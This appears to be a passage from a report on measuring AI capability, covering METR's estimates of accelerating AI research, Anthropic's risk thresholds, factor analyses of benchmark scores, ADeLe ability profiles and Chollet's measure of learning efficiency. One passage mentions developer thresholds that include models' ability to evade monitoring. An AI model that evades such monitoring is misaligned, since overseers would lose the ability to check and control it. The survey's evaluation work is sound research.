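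The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding unreleased internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Including models from every developer lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different subsets of models and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well.

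The cause of the current acceleration is also disputed. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have received the same boost from reasoning training a year later. This would explain why the frontier has not sped up twice, and it would make METR's figure a poor measure of how much AI is helping with research.

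The exact figure matters because Anthropic had used a doubling as a reference point. Its public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. None of these methods can distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

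A month later, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's proposal that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and it can rank models differently from the AECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the AECI to o3's 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Developers could also change their loss by altering the training data or the test format, and a limit on loss might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic instead favours combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

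The equal-units objection applies to only some of these proposals. A rule that no developer may exceed a score of 170 until monitoring improves needs only a reliable ranking of models, so it would work on any of the scales in the table above if the limit were converted. A rule that takes effect when the pace of progress doubles needs equal units, and the same models could trigger it on one scale but not on another. Developers could avoid the problem by setting a minimum time between two fixed scores, such as six months between 160 and 170.

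## Do AI systems have one general ability or several?

The ECI gives each system a single capability number, which works well only if one ability accounts for most of the differences between systems. If systems differ in several separate abilities, the capability boundary is the edge of a region instead of a single threshold. Two systems with the same score can then fail at different tasks.

Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence to explain it. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, is now the main tool for studying the question in AI systems.

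### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports the correlations below, calculated from the scores of 591 language models. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in Winogrande, it resolves an ambiguity in a sentence. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. The last test combines questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics.

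| | Winogrande | GSM8K | Algebra and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Winogrande | | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | | | 0.80 |

All six correlations are positive, so perhaps scores on all four tests depend on one ability. A test's loading is its correlation with that ability. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72.

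One can check this without knowing the loadings by dividing the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlations within the pairs. If there were only one ability, each product should equal all four loadings multiplied together, so every way of pairing the tests should give the same answer. Pairing HellaSwag with GSM8K gives 0.58 × 0.73, or 0.42. Pairing HellaSwag with the algebra and statistics test gives 0.61 × 0.69, also 0.42. But pairing the two language tests and the two maths tests gives 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, so one ability is not enough to explain the table.

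With dozens of tests, analysts instead calculate the table's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures the variation along one dimension, where 1 equals the variation of a single test. For this table, the eigenvalues are 3.18, 0.58, 0.20 and 0.03. The first dimension is overall performance, which accounts for 80% of the total variation. The second accounts for about 15% and separates models that are relatively good at language from those relatively good at maths.

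Analysts then need a rule for deciding how many dimensions to keep as factors:

- Under Kaiser's rule, they keep every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it carries more variation than a single test. This gives one factor.
- Under a variance threshold of 85%, they add dimensions until the total passes 85%. This gives two factors.
- In parallel analysis, they keep only dimensions with larger eigenvalues than random scores would produce. For 591 models and four tests, random scores give eigenvalues close to 1, so this also gives one factor.

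Two of these rules don't count the difference between language and maths as a separate factor, although it is clear in the correlations. A finding of "one factor" therefore doesn't rule out others that were too small for the rule to count.

### Three factors, one factor, eight factors

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three abilities in an early study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They kept factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the skill of predicting text, which pretraining loss measures), using a rule that balances fit against simplicity. The three factors together accounted for 82% of the variation.

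The sample included only 29 models, 17 of them from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, although a second statistical method produced nearly the same groups of tasks. Much of the evidence for a separate reasoning ability came from two closely related OpenAI models, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor. No other model scored above 1.04.

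Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, versus about 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

They had also predicted four narrower abilities below the general one, but that model gave impossible values when they fitted it. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, yet a one-factor model fitted badly. The version they accepted has a strong general factor, a weaker one for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. "One general factor" is a fair summary of this result, but it omits the weaker factor, which they needed to fit the data.

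The choice of tests probably made the general factor look stronger. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. None covered spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the factor. Many of their tests were also very long, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations in human data. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

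More recent studies differ on the number of factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variation. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, studied 60 models on 44 tasks and kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

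Much of this disagreement could come from the methods. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with an 85% variance threshold. Kaiser's rule keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, so a factor must explain more than 10% of the total variation when there are 10 benchmarks, but only 2.3% when there are 44. The rule also makes no allowance for chance, and would usually keep more than a dozen factors from random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks.

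Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their factors were uncorrelated. Zhu objects that this assumption splits a strong general factor, if one exists, across several factors, so that it cannot appear as one. Researchers who allow factors to correlate can find both separate abilities and a general tendency to be good at all of them.

All eight factors reappeared with little change when Maimon and colleagues repeatedly left out 30% of the models. But some of the factors are weak. For example, no task has a loading above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement, so that factor accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in any task's scores. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

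Factor analysis also can't reveal an ability that none of the tests require. Haznitrama and colleagues built a benchmark from tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They tested only ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher, but the result is a reason to doubt that a general factor from standard benchmarks covers every kind of reasoning.

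### Why scores can rise together without a single cause

A factor describes differences between systems and is not necessarily a part or process inside any of them. If all models were equally good at arithmetic, no arithmetic factor would appear, even if every model used arithmetic all the time. Adding much weaker or stronger models to the sample could also change the set of factors.

Progress over time can create a general factor by itself. Suppose three generations of systems average 25%, 45% and 65% on both a coding test and a translation test. Each generation has four systems, one for each combination of scoring 5 points above or below the generation's average on the two tests. The correlation between coding and translation scores is zero within each generation but 0.91 across all 12 systems.

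Both scores may have risen for separate reasons or for a shared one. Developers might have added better code to the training data and, separately, more text in other languages, or they might have built larger models, which improved both skills at once. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so size mattered but left most of the variation unexplained.

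Many models also share training data or descend from the same base model. A hundred modified copies of one model inherit most of its strengths and weaknesses, so they don't count as a hundred independent observations. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, a method that would miss relatives with different names. Their results barely changed across three ways of removing duplicates, which is reassuring, though relatives could have remained in all three samples.

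Psychologists have proposed several explanations of the human pattern that don't involve general intelligence. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could arise from many small, independent abilities if each test draws on a large sample of them. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, all equally important, and each test uses a random 60. Two tests will share 36 abilities on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Every pair of tests will correlate positively, and factor analysis will find one strong general factor, although no ability is common to all the tests.

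According to mutualism, a more recent theory, separate abilities strengthen one another as they develop. A child who reads well can learn more mathematics from books, and practice in mathematics may improve the child's reasoning about what they read. The abilities become correlated even if they began independent. Something similar could happen in a language model if training on code also improved its logical reasoning.

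All of these explanations predict positive correlations, so correlations alone can't show which is right. Changing a system and seeing which abilities change with it is more informative. Burnell and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this kind because they include both the original GPT-3 models and versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The smallest GPT-3 model scored −0.5 on the language modelling factor, while its instruction-trained counterpart scored −4.0. On comprehension, the counterpart did slightly better, at −2.0 instead of −2.2. If a single ability determined both scores, they should have moved in the same direction.

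Even a real common cause might not be intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning skill acquired through training on similar material. A student can also do well in every subject on an exam by having studied them all.

### Zhu's test of the general factor

Zhu's 2026 study of benchmarks for paid work and multi-step tool use analyzed the same scores with two kinds of test, one based on factor analysis and one on prediction. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026. Because that leaderboard overlaps with the source Haznitrama and colleagues used, the general factors found in the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

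Zhu kept 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results rest on those 96. Four of the benchmarks are "economic":

- GDPval has judges compare systems' work on professional tasks.
- Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of tasks that a system carries out by typing commands to a computer.
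- τ³-Banking covers multi-step banking work.
- τ²-Bench tests agents that use tools while talking to a simulated customer.

Zhu set four hypotheses and the thresholds for passing them before capturing the data. According to the computer's file records, the plan predates the data by 59 minutes, though Zhu deposited the plan publicly only after the data had been captured. The second hypothesis has two parts.

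| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| 2a. That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505 | Yes |
| 2b. Adjusting for date shrinks its share | By at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points | No |
| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor specific to them | Only one factor kept | No |
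| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Reliable gain overall, and a gain on most of the four benchmarks | Gain on three of four | Yes, with linear methods |

The 74.5% is a share of common variance, the variation that benchmarks share, so it can't be compared directly with Ilić and Gignac's 66% or Haznitrama and colleagues' 75%, which are shares of total variance. It comes from a three-factor version of the analysis, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition.

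### How much of the factor is release date?

To remove the effect of time, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then repeated the factor analysis on the differences between the actual scores and the line. A model therefore counted as strong only if it scored higher than expected for its release date. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

The drop fell short of the threshold by 0.1 points, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or a very large one. The result also depends on how one counts models. Under the original plan of one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points, which would have passed. Zhu instead made the larger set of configurations the main analysis and reported the failure. The threshold was somewhat arbitrary, since Zhu had based it on a misreading of Kearns's results.

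The general factor is therefore closely associated with release date, but date probably doesn't fully explain it. Companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones, and the large ones tend to be better at most things. Zhu adjusted for both training compute and date in the 58 cases where compute was known. The drop was 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 points when adjusting for date alone in the same cases, so there is no sign in this small sample that compute explains what date doesn't.

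A leaderboard that ranks models released a year apart mostly reflects how recent they are. But a buyer comparing two models from the same month needs to know how models differ when release date is held fixed.

### Do the economic benchmarks measure something separate?

After the date adjustment, parallel analysis still gave only one factor, so the third hypothesis failed. Zhu then ran an exploratory analysis with three factors and found that all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. A difficult coding benchmark (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69) also loaded most heavily on that factor, and both had higher loadings on it than the two τ-family benchmarks. The factor is therefore not specific to paid work, and it also correlates strongly with another of the three.

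To test the fourth hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factor scores. The predictions came from ridge regression, which adds up weighted scores while keeping the weights small. Each prediction was for configurations that had not been used to fit the factors or the regression.

The plain average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores. The three factors explained 81%, which includes about a sixth of the variation the average had missed. Compared with the average, they reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where a benchmark's total variation is 1. The reduction was about the same with one row per base model, and grew when Zhu used four or five factors.

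The result reversed with methods based on decision trees, which divide systems into groups by score. Three factors predicted worse than the average on all four benchmarks, raising the squared error by 0.23 with one tree method and 0.18 with the other. There is good reason to trust the linear result more, because the tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even when they used only the average, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. However, the plan had not specified which method would decide the hypothesis, and Zhu reported ridge regression as the main result because it had the lowest error.

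The gain is also weak evidence about economic benchmarks in particular. Three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks too, by 0.048 on average. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

The first factor's weak relationship to economic scores is a further reason to be cautious about treating a factor as a real ability. This factor accounted for most of the common variance, but alone it explained only 11% of the variation in hidden economic scores, far less than the plain average did. Zhu notes that the data determine the factor's direction only weakly, so small changes in the calculation can shift it.

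### How both tests can be right

Structural and predictive tests require different evidence of a second ability. With 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, a second factor needed an eigenvalue of 1.57 to stand out from random data, but its eigenvalue was 0.91. A real but modest ability that affects only a few benchmarks would fail that test, yet it would still improve predictions if it carried some information that the average loses.

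The table of four tests shows the same thing on a small scale. Parallel analysis gives one factor, but keeping maths and language scores separate improves predictions of a model's score in algebra and statistics. The average of the other three tests, on a common scale, explains 62% of the variation in that score, and GSM8K alone explains 64%. Using GSM8K and the average of the two language tests as separate predictors explains 69%. Someone choosing a model for mathematical work would therefore do better to look at the maths and language scores separately.

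## Can a profile of abilities describe the limit better than one number?

A profile gives a system a separate level on each of several abilities, so the capability boundary is the edge of a region in the space of those abilities. Abilities found by factor analysis depend on which systems are in the sample. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues instead choose the abilities in advance and rate how much of each one a task demands, so they can profile a system from its own results alone.

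### Rating what a task demands

The method uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. An atypical question is unlike anything on the internet or in textbooks, so a system is unlikely to have memorised it. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer. Ten simple additions have more volume than one, though each needs the same arithmetic. In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, describes METR's time horizon as very similar to volume. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will fail, which is 75% for a question with four options.

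Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high or beyond), and a written rubric describes every level with three examples. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

As a rule of thumb, nearly everyone can answer a level-1 question, about one person in 100 a level-3 question, and about one in 10,000 a level-5 question. Zhou and colleagues apply this rule to every scale so that a 4 in logic is comparable to a 4 in chemistry. They have not yet calibrated the levels against how many people actually succeed.

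ADeLe draws on 21,996 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with up to 500 questions per task. It leaves out questions that GPT-4o flagged as badly worded, subjective or wrongly marked, and questions on which two AI graders couldn't agree whether GPT-4o's answer was right. GPT-4o rated the remaining 16,108 on all 18 scales. Because these questions have clear answers, the resulting profiles are weak evidence of ability on work that is hard to mark.

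### From ratings to a profile

To find a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues first select the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They then calculate the success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling logistic curve. The ability is the area under this curve, which is almost the same as the level at which the curve crosses 50% if the system nearly always succeeds at level 0.

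For example, 3,785 questions met this condition for knowledge of the natural sciences. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of them correctly, and its curve gave an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions would lower the model's average score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

In an invented example of how abilities and demands combine, a system must estimate a patient's kidney function from a two-page record without being given the formula. Finding the right figures demands attention at level 3, the calculation demands quantitative reasoning at level 2, and knowing the formula demands applied science at level 4. The next table compares two systems whose ability levels each add up to 12.

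| | Attention | Quantitative reasoning | Applied science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of the question | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| System F's ability | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| F's chance on this scale alone | 73% | 95% | 27% |
| System G's ability | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| G's chance on this scale alone | 73% | 88% | 50% |

The chances come from a simple formula in the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The formula applies the logistic function to ability minus demand on each scale, and one version then takes the geometric mean of the results. With only these three scales, F's overall chance is 57% and G's is 69%. The full formula uses all 18 scales and unguessability.

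The geometric mean lies between a plain average, which would give F 65%, and a strict bottleneck, which would give it 27%. Unlike a total of 12, the profile also suggests what to improve. One more level in applied science would raise F's overall chance from 57% to 70%, while one more level in quantitative reasoning would raise it only to 58%.

### Checking the ratings against people

Five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise, they used the majority rating. They measured agreement with an index that equals 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for random ones. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings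 was 0.86.

These figures are compatible with many small disagreements. On a six-level scale, two raters who always differed by exactly one level would score about 0.83 under the standard formula. One level is a large error if it represents a tenfold change in how many people can answer. The raters were all co-authors of the paper, and some of the hardest questions were beyond their expertise. The check is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as the raters did, but weaker evidence that the levels are right.

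### What the profiles showed

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, all now well behind the best systems. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, did better than others at logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding minds. Even a reasoning model with only 7 billion parameters showed these gains. The result for understanding minds is tentative, because only about 300 questions depended mainly on that ability.

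In both the Meta and DeepSeek families, abilities rose only slightly between the second-largest model and the largest. Ability levels don't saturate as percentages do, so the slowdown is harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale. But the evidence comes from only two families, and some abilities were above level 5, where there were no questions to test them. Those values depend on extrapolating a curve that the researchers forced towards zero success at level 20.

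The profiles help to explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logic and 4.2 in abstraction. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems that require levels of around 4 and sometimes 5. Someone judging whether the model can reason would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which benchmark they looked at.

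The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH, although GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge, so a low score there may have little to do with reasoning.

### Benchmarks that miss their label

Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to check whether benchmarks test what their designers say they test. They set two conditions:

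- Demand for the intended ability should average at least 2 and vary widely, with a standard deviation of at least 1.
- Demand for every other ability should average less than 2.

None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions in full. The table gives five examples.

| Benchmark | Designers' label | Demands that were high and varied |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge and calculation | Attention |
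| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happen | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT | Critical thinking and problem-solving | Atypicality |
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | Knowledge of applied and natural sciences |

Six of the 20 benchmarks had no demand that was both high and varied. For each of the other 14, the ADeLe Team took the number of abilities that the benchmark was both intended to measure and did measure, and divided it by the number that it was intended to measure, did measure, or both. SciBench scored highest, at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero.

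Success on MedCalcBench may still require medical knowledge despite these results. A benchmark whose questions all demand level 4 in mathematics would fail the first condition because the demand never varies, even though nobody could pass it without mathematics. It would be a reasonable test of whether a system's mathematical ability reaches level 4, but a poor way to find the limit of that ability. The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary, since a standard deviation of 0.9 fails and 1.0 passes. The better supported conclusion is that a percentage on these benchmarks usually mixes several demands, so readers can't tell from a low score which demand caused the failures.

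### Profiles modelled on human abilities

Other profiles also separate abilities but don't rate individual tasks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators have nine scales with five levels each, and the areas they cover include language, social interaction, vision and robotics.

Experts assign the OECD levels by judgement, which makes the indicators simpler and lets them cover machines that could never take the same written test. The ADeLe Team considers the indicators a useful complement for policymakers, but prefers levels calculated from a system's successes and failures. An expert's level has no stated success rate, so readers can't treat it as a 50% boundary, and a different panel might choose another level.

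*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are organised. It scores an AI system in ten domains, including mathematics, vision and long-term memory. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and the total represents progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper compares to the abilities of a well-educated adult.

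Very different systems can have the same total. Suppose one system scores 6 in each of ten domains, and another scores 10 in six of them and 0 in the other four, including the storage of new long-term memories. Both total 60. The first might do passable work on a month-long project, while the second could be excellent on any single day but would start each morning with no memory of the day before. The geometric mean of the ten scores would be 6 for the first system and 0 for the second, but it would also be 0 for a system that scored 0 in only one domain and did well in the other nine.

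The domain scores show the difference that the total hides, but they still measure only the share of a set of tests that a system passes. The ADeLe Team criticises such profiles for lacking general scales that apply to both abilities and tasks.

### Are the 18 scales separate?

A profile adds little if its scales all measure the same thing. Across the 16,108 questions, most pairs of demands were weakly or moderately correlated. Two correlations exceeded 0.8, linking the scale for learning and abstraction to those for logical reasoning and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

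Zhou and colleagues reply that two abilities are distinct if many conceivable tasks need a lot of one and little of the other. Today's benchmarks may contain few such tasks. Zhou and colleagues also expect some scales to become more useful as AI changes. For example, reasoning scales might not have separated the models of early 2024 well, but they became informative once reasoning models appeared.

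This is a good reason to keep the concepts apart, but it doesn't separate the measurements. Suppose almost every question at level 4 in abstraction is also at level 4 in logic. A system that is weak only in logic will fail these questions, which will also lower its measured ability in abstraction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that their way of isolating each scale depends on such correlations. Adding copies of the same questions would not change a measured ability of 4.3, but adding questions that combine the demands differently could. The best remedy, which Zhou and colleagues also recommend, is to write questions that place a high demand on one ability and little on the rest.

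### Do human categories fit machines?

The scales draw on research into animals and AI as well as people, and Zhou and colleagues do not assume that abilities are structured the same way in machines as in humans. In an earlier version of the paper, they argued that some human categories reveal little about AI, such as working memory and processing speed, both of which Hendrycks and colleagues include.

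The levels still depend on people, because the rule of thumb ranks questions by how few humans can answer them. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but a calculator does it instantly, so the scales are useful for AI only if systems fail more often as the rated demand rises. When Zhou and colleagues looked at questions on which one demand dominated, they found this pattern for every scale except spatial reasoning, or 17 of the 18. They attribute the weak results on spatial reasoning and a few other scales to a shortage of suitable questions, which is plausible but untested.

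They also describe the levels as a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. By their rule of thumb, about one person in 100,000 could answer a level-6 question, compared with one in 100 at level 3, so success is a thousand times rarer. "Twice as demanding" therefore depends on their choice to count in powers of ten and on where they put zero. The equal-units objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index applies here too, but a profile can still show which demands exceed a system's abilities.

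The initial choice of categories evidently matters, although the ADeLe Team argues that it matters little if researchers test the categories against real results and keep those that predict success. In the supplement, two other sets of categories predicted success much less well than the team's own. One was Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers often use.

### Could automated ratings drift?

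GPT-4o rated the questions, so a different rater could shift the whole scale. If a newer model rated every question half a level lower, every system's measured ability would fall by half a level, even though the systems had not changed.

Zhou and colleagues tested two replacements for GPT-4o as the rater. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human ratings almost as well as GPT-4o did. Its agreement averaged 0.83 but was only 0.67 for knowledge of formal sciences such as mathematics. A much smaller Llama model averaged 0.74, and 0.54 on that scale. Capable raters are broadly interchangeable, though less so on some scales. Zhou and colleagues expect ratings to improve as models do, but profiles made with an improved rater would not be comparable with older ones unless someone rated the old questions again. DeepSeek-V3 is a safer long-term standard than a model that a company can withdraw, because anyone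 can keep a copy and use it unchanged.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 systems tested, so its blind spots could have affected both its ratings and its answers. In the sample that people had rated, the gap between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs was, on average, barely correlated with whether GPT-4o answered correctly (−0.06 across the scales). But with only 50 questions per scale, individual correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, so the test can't rule out a problem on particular scales.

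### Can anyone use 18 numbers?

A manager choosing an AI system may not know whether a job needs level 3 or level 4 in metacognition. Rating tasks by hand is also slow. The human raters usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so rating the same 50 on all 18 scales would take about 9 to 18 hours. Zhou and colleagues' solution is to have a language model rate each new task and have software compare the task's demands with each system's profile, then send the task to the most suitable system or to a person.

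A shorter profile may be enough for some purposes. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a system would answer a question correctly, and scored its predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On familiar kinds of task, it scored 0.84 with all 19 ratings, 0.81 with the six most useful, and 0.73 with only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty. The six ratings therefore gave most of the improvement over a single rating.

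The most informative ratings differed between model families. Logical reasoning and volume were among the top ten for the OpenAI and Meta models, but neither was in the top ten for the DeepSeek models. A short profile designed around one family could therefore omit a demand that matters for another.

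## How can the speed of learning a new task be measured?

A profile describes what a system can do when tested, but not how much practice it needed to learn to do it. For measures of adaptation speed, the capability boundary is the amount of experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill on a new task.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the best-known case for this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

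### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills on tasks that require adaptation. For reaching a good enough level of skill, the formula is:

I = average over all tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- The scope is the set of tasks that the comparison covers.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
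- ω is the value that the evaluator places on solving it, which makes different tasks comparable.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of practice with its feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that lead to the required skill, so a system that learns the task half the time loses half the credit.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the extent to which the test demands more than the practice did.
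- P is the system's priors, meaning what it knew about the task at the start.
- E is the relevant new information that it received during practice.

GD, P and E are all measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. If that program is 100 bits long and the system's initial state supplies 20 of them, P is 0.2. GD is the share of the program that remains unexplained given both the initial state and the shortest program that performed perfectly during practice.

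Suppose that during practice a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both examples, but in the test −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. Systems that keep only the simplest rule that worked before do worse on tasks with high generalisation difficulty.

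Experience excludes information that is irrelevant or that the system has already learned. If a fast learner gets everything useful from the first ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred, then experience in the formula is ten steps for the first and a hundred for the second, even if both are given all hundred.

In the next example, two hypothetical systems are certain to learn the same task to the same level, and ω and θ are both 1.

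| | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

B needs only a quarter as much experience but scores about a ninth as much, because it began with most of the solution. That prior knowledge lowers its score in two ways, by raising P and by leaving little to generalise. Most buyers would still prefer B, because the formula measures how well a system handles unfamiliar situations, not how soon it becomes useful.

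Nobody has computed the formula directly. Its quantities depend on shortest programs, which no general method can find. Universal intelligence has the same problem. Calculating a language model's priors would require finding, for each task, the shortest program that turns the model's billions of parameters into a solution. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical. The evaluator also has to choose the scope and the values.

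Chollet recommends a simpler comparison, in which evaluators choose systems with similar priors, fix the tasks and the required skill level, and see which system reaches that level with the least experience. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chollet's 2019 paper presents the definition as useful, not as the only true one.

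### Simpler measures of adaptation

The simplest measure is the slope of the learning curve. Suppose two systems try a new kind of maze, with these success rates:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System J | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| System K | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% |

System J improves by 20 points per attempt and system K by 5, so J has the steeper curve. But K is better on every attempt and reaches 70% first. The slope favours systems that start badly, and a system that succeeds from the beginning has a slope of zero. The total gain over repeated attempts has the same weakness. SEA-Eval, a benchmark for agents meant to improve from task to task, uses gains of this kind.

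Another approach is to change a task that the system has already mastered and count the interactions it needs to recover. NovGrid does this in small grid worlds, for example by changing which key opens a door. Because the system was competent before the change, it is less likely to look like a fast learner just because it started badly. The count still depends on how much the change disrupted the system's performance. A system whose success rate drops from 90% to 80% has less to recover than one whose rate drops to 20%, and the smaller drop may itself indicate flexibility.

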